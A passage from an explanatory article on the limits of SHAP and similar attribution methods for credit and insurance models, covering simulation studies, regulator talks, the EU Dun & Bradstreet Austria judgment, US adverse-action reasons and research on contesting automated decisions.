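| Model | Cases per feature | Shapley effects | SAGE | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 5 | 0.81 | 0.74 | Not tested |
| Logistic regression | 18 | 0.85 | 0.82 | Not tested |
| XGBoost | 100 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
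| XGBoost | 200 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.69 |

With 100 cases per feature, Shapley effects, SAGE and SHAP almost never found the correct set of features for XGBoost. With 200, Shapley effects and SAGE found it most of the time, but SHAP rarely did. The XGBoost models always classified the test data almost perfectly, so good predictions did not show that the selected features were correct. The researchers also gave the methods the number of features to pick, an advantage that analysts lack.

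### Correlated features in credit models

In June 2026, Cickovic and Serafino, two members of the Bank of England's model review staff, raised similar concerns about lending. Their staff blog post, *Explainability in machine learning*, argues that attribution methods are unreliable because they assume that features are independent. The post expresses their own views and is not supervisory guidance.

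They simulated two data sets, each with 50,000 rows and 50 features, and made the outcome a weighted sum of the features plus noise. The features were independent in one data set and mostly weakly correlated in the other, with a median absolute correlation of about 0.20. They fitted four types of model to each and ranked the features with SHAP, LIME and two other methods. They compared the rankings with the true weights and repeated the whole procedure 500 times.

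Every method recovered the true order almost perfectly when the features were independent. With correlated features, the median rank correlation typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, and was negative in some runs. Features among the three most important sometimes dropped out of the top ten.

This is good evidence against using a SHAP ranking to learn what drives defaults. It is weaker evidence that SHAP misdescribes the models, because the SHAP rankings were compared with the weights that generated the data. If a model relies on monthly repayments as a stand-in for loan size, a SHAP ranking that puts repayments first describes the model correctly.

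Correlation alone would not ruin the ranking for every model. A linear regression on 50,000 rows should estimate its weights accurately when correlations are around 0.2, and marginal SHAP follows those weights even if the features are correlated. A poor ranking for such a model would have another cause, such as a few much stronger correlations or features with very different spreads.

Cickovic and Serafino suggest grouping related features and explaining each group as a whole. They consider conditional and causal versions of SHAP too demanding and fragile for routine use. They also suggest changing a model's inputs and observing the effect on its output, advice that follows from the impossibility theorem for attributions.

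In 2019, women appeared to get lower credit limits on the Apple Card than men with similar finances, although gender was not an input. SHAP could not have settled the case, because a feature that is not in the model has no marginal SHAP value. Comparing outcomes between groups is the better test.

### A presentation to insurance supervisors

In February 2026, Raymond Sheh of Johns Hopkins University spoke about SHAP to a book club of the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), whose members are US state insurance regulators. The slides, *Shapley Values and the Reason for Explanation* (Sheh, 2026), are training material, not an NAIC position, and include a note that the opinions are personal.

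Sheh's main example is a model that uses age and height. To explain a prediction for a one-year-old, marginal SHAP combines the child's age with heights from the whole training set. If most people in the training set are adults, the calculation gives more weight to one-year-olds who are six feet tall than to those who are two feet tall. The training set contains no six-foot one-year-olds, so the model's output for them may be close to arbitrary.

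Sheh treats SHAP as an explanation of the model rather than of reality, so an explanation that makes no sense in the real world can be a good explanation of a bad model. A SHAP explanation is also valid for only one case and does not show what a small change would do. Sheh therefore advises regulators to decide what they need an explanation for before accepting a method, and suggests that a readable model may be a better choice.

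This advice agrees with what other researchers have proved, but Sheh gets one detail wrong in writing that the Shapley formula gives larger teams more weight than smaller ones. In the slides' example of three people in a kayak, joining an empty boat and joining the other two both have a weight of 1/3.

### The right to an explanation in EU law

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, concerns a woman identified as CK. A mobile operator refused her a €10-a-month contract after Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment rated her as not creditworthy. When she asked how the rating had been produced, the company gave her information suggesting that her credit standing was very good. An Austrian court ruled that the company had not properly explained the assessment, and a second court asked the Court of Justice what a proper explanation would contain.

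The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. The Court held that this is a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, and must let people see which of their data the company used. A complex formula or a description of every step of the calculation is not enough.

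A company that claims the information is a trade secret has to give the disputed material to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

The judgment does not mention SHAP or any other explanation method. Its one concrete suggestion is that the Austrian court could accept an explanation of how far different personal data would have changed the result. SHAP does not provide this, because an attribution for income does not show what rise in income would have led to approval. A lender can find this out by running the model with other incomes.

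SHAP values might form part of an acceptable explanation if the lender also states in plain language which applicants it used as the comparison group. No ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* has settled that point, and the Court left the facts to the Austrian court.

Two other EU laws contain similar rights, though neither prescribes SHAP. *The Hollow Explanation* (SmarterArticles, 2026), a blog post, summarises them. Since 20 November 2026, the revised Consumer Credit Directive has entitled borrowers to a clear explanation when a credit assessment involves automated processing. Article 86 of the AI Act provides for an explanation of the role certain high-risk systems play in a decision.

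### Reasons for refusal in US lending

US lenders have a narrower duty under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Their statement of reasons for refusing credit must be specific and give the principal reasons. A lender cannot just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or did not meet internal standards.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB) *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) dealt with how Regulation B's requirement to give specific reasons applies to credit decisions based on complex algorithms. A second circular (2023) addressed whether lenders could rely on a standard checklist when its reasons did not fit. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists the first as withdrawn on 12 May 2025, and the law firm WBK's *Federal Regulatory Developments* reports that the agency withdrew several items on this subject. Withdrawing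 guidance does not change Regulation B, so lenders still have to give specific reasons.

A ranked list of attributions seems a natural source of principal reasons, and the rule on stating reasons neither requires nor forbids using one. Reasons taken from such a list depend on the background data. In the earlier example of an applicant with five years in the same job, job history could be a reason for refusal only if the lender used established customers, rather than recent applicants, as the background.

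Hwang and colleagues found that the top feature can change between runs when background rows are drawn at random, so two notices about the same refusal could give different main reasons. A lender that uses SHAP for these notices should fix the background data in advance and check that the leading reasons stay the same across repeated runs.

### Can an explanation show that a decision was wrong?

According to SmarterArticles, three researchers in Germany have shown that people cannot use the most popular explanation methods to find out whether a decision about them was wrong. The theorems in their paper, *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026), cover LIME, counterfactual explanations (similar inputs that would get a different decision) and Anchors (which looks for conditions under which similar inputs nearly always get the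 same decision), but not SHAP.

Freiesleben and colleagues start from a lender's own standard, such as approving anyone with at least an 80% chance of repaying. A refusal is wrong by this standard if the applicant's features in fact imply a chance of at least 80%. The applicant cannot observe this chance, but may have a sound intuition about how the model ought to behave.

A counterfactual explanation may show that the lender would have approved an almost identical applicant. If both applicants deserve the same decision, one of the decisions must be wrong, but the explanation does not show which. The results for the other methods are similar. If LIME shows that a higher income lowers the score when it should raise it, and LIME's simple model fits well enough, the lender's model must be inaccurate somewhere near the applicant. That error need not affect the applicant's own decision.

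The same conclusion holds for SHAP, for a simpler reason. SHAP values depend only on the model, the applicant's data and the background rows. They are the same whether or not the applicant would have repaid, so they cannot by themselves show that a refusal was wrong. They are also harder to check against intuition than LIME explanations, because SHAP can give income a negative attribution even when the model treats income sensibly.

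However, people can have good reasons to challenge a decision without proving that it was wrong. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) uses a lower standard, under which an explanation must give someone sufficient grounds to demand that the decision be revoked. If the exact marginal SHAP value for sex is not zero, the model's output must respond to that field for some inputs. This could support a discrimination complaint even if the applicant would not have repaid. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that people can raise such ethical objections but set them aside.

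One proposed justification for reversing a decision is an error in the applicant's data that changes the result once corrected. Attributions can help by showing which entries to check first, but the lender has to rerun the model to find out whether the correction matters. The Court of Justice has confirmed that people have a right to check their data. Another proposed justification is relevant information that the model did not consider, such as proof of a new job.

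The third is disagreement among equally good models. Suppose seven of ten such models refuse an applicant and three approve. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that a model picked at random then has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about this person. But this doesn't show that the lender's refusal was wrong, because the three models that approve may be the ones in error. Like the counterfactual explanation, the disagreement shows only that there is an error somewhere. The applicant can still fairly object that the outcome depended on an arbitrary choice of model.

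They also go further than the Court, arguing that explanations of this kind alone should not count as an adequate effort to comply with the GDPR. The Court accepted that telling CK how different data would have changed her result, which is essentially a counterfactual explanation, could be sufficiently transparent.
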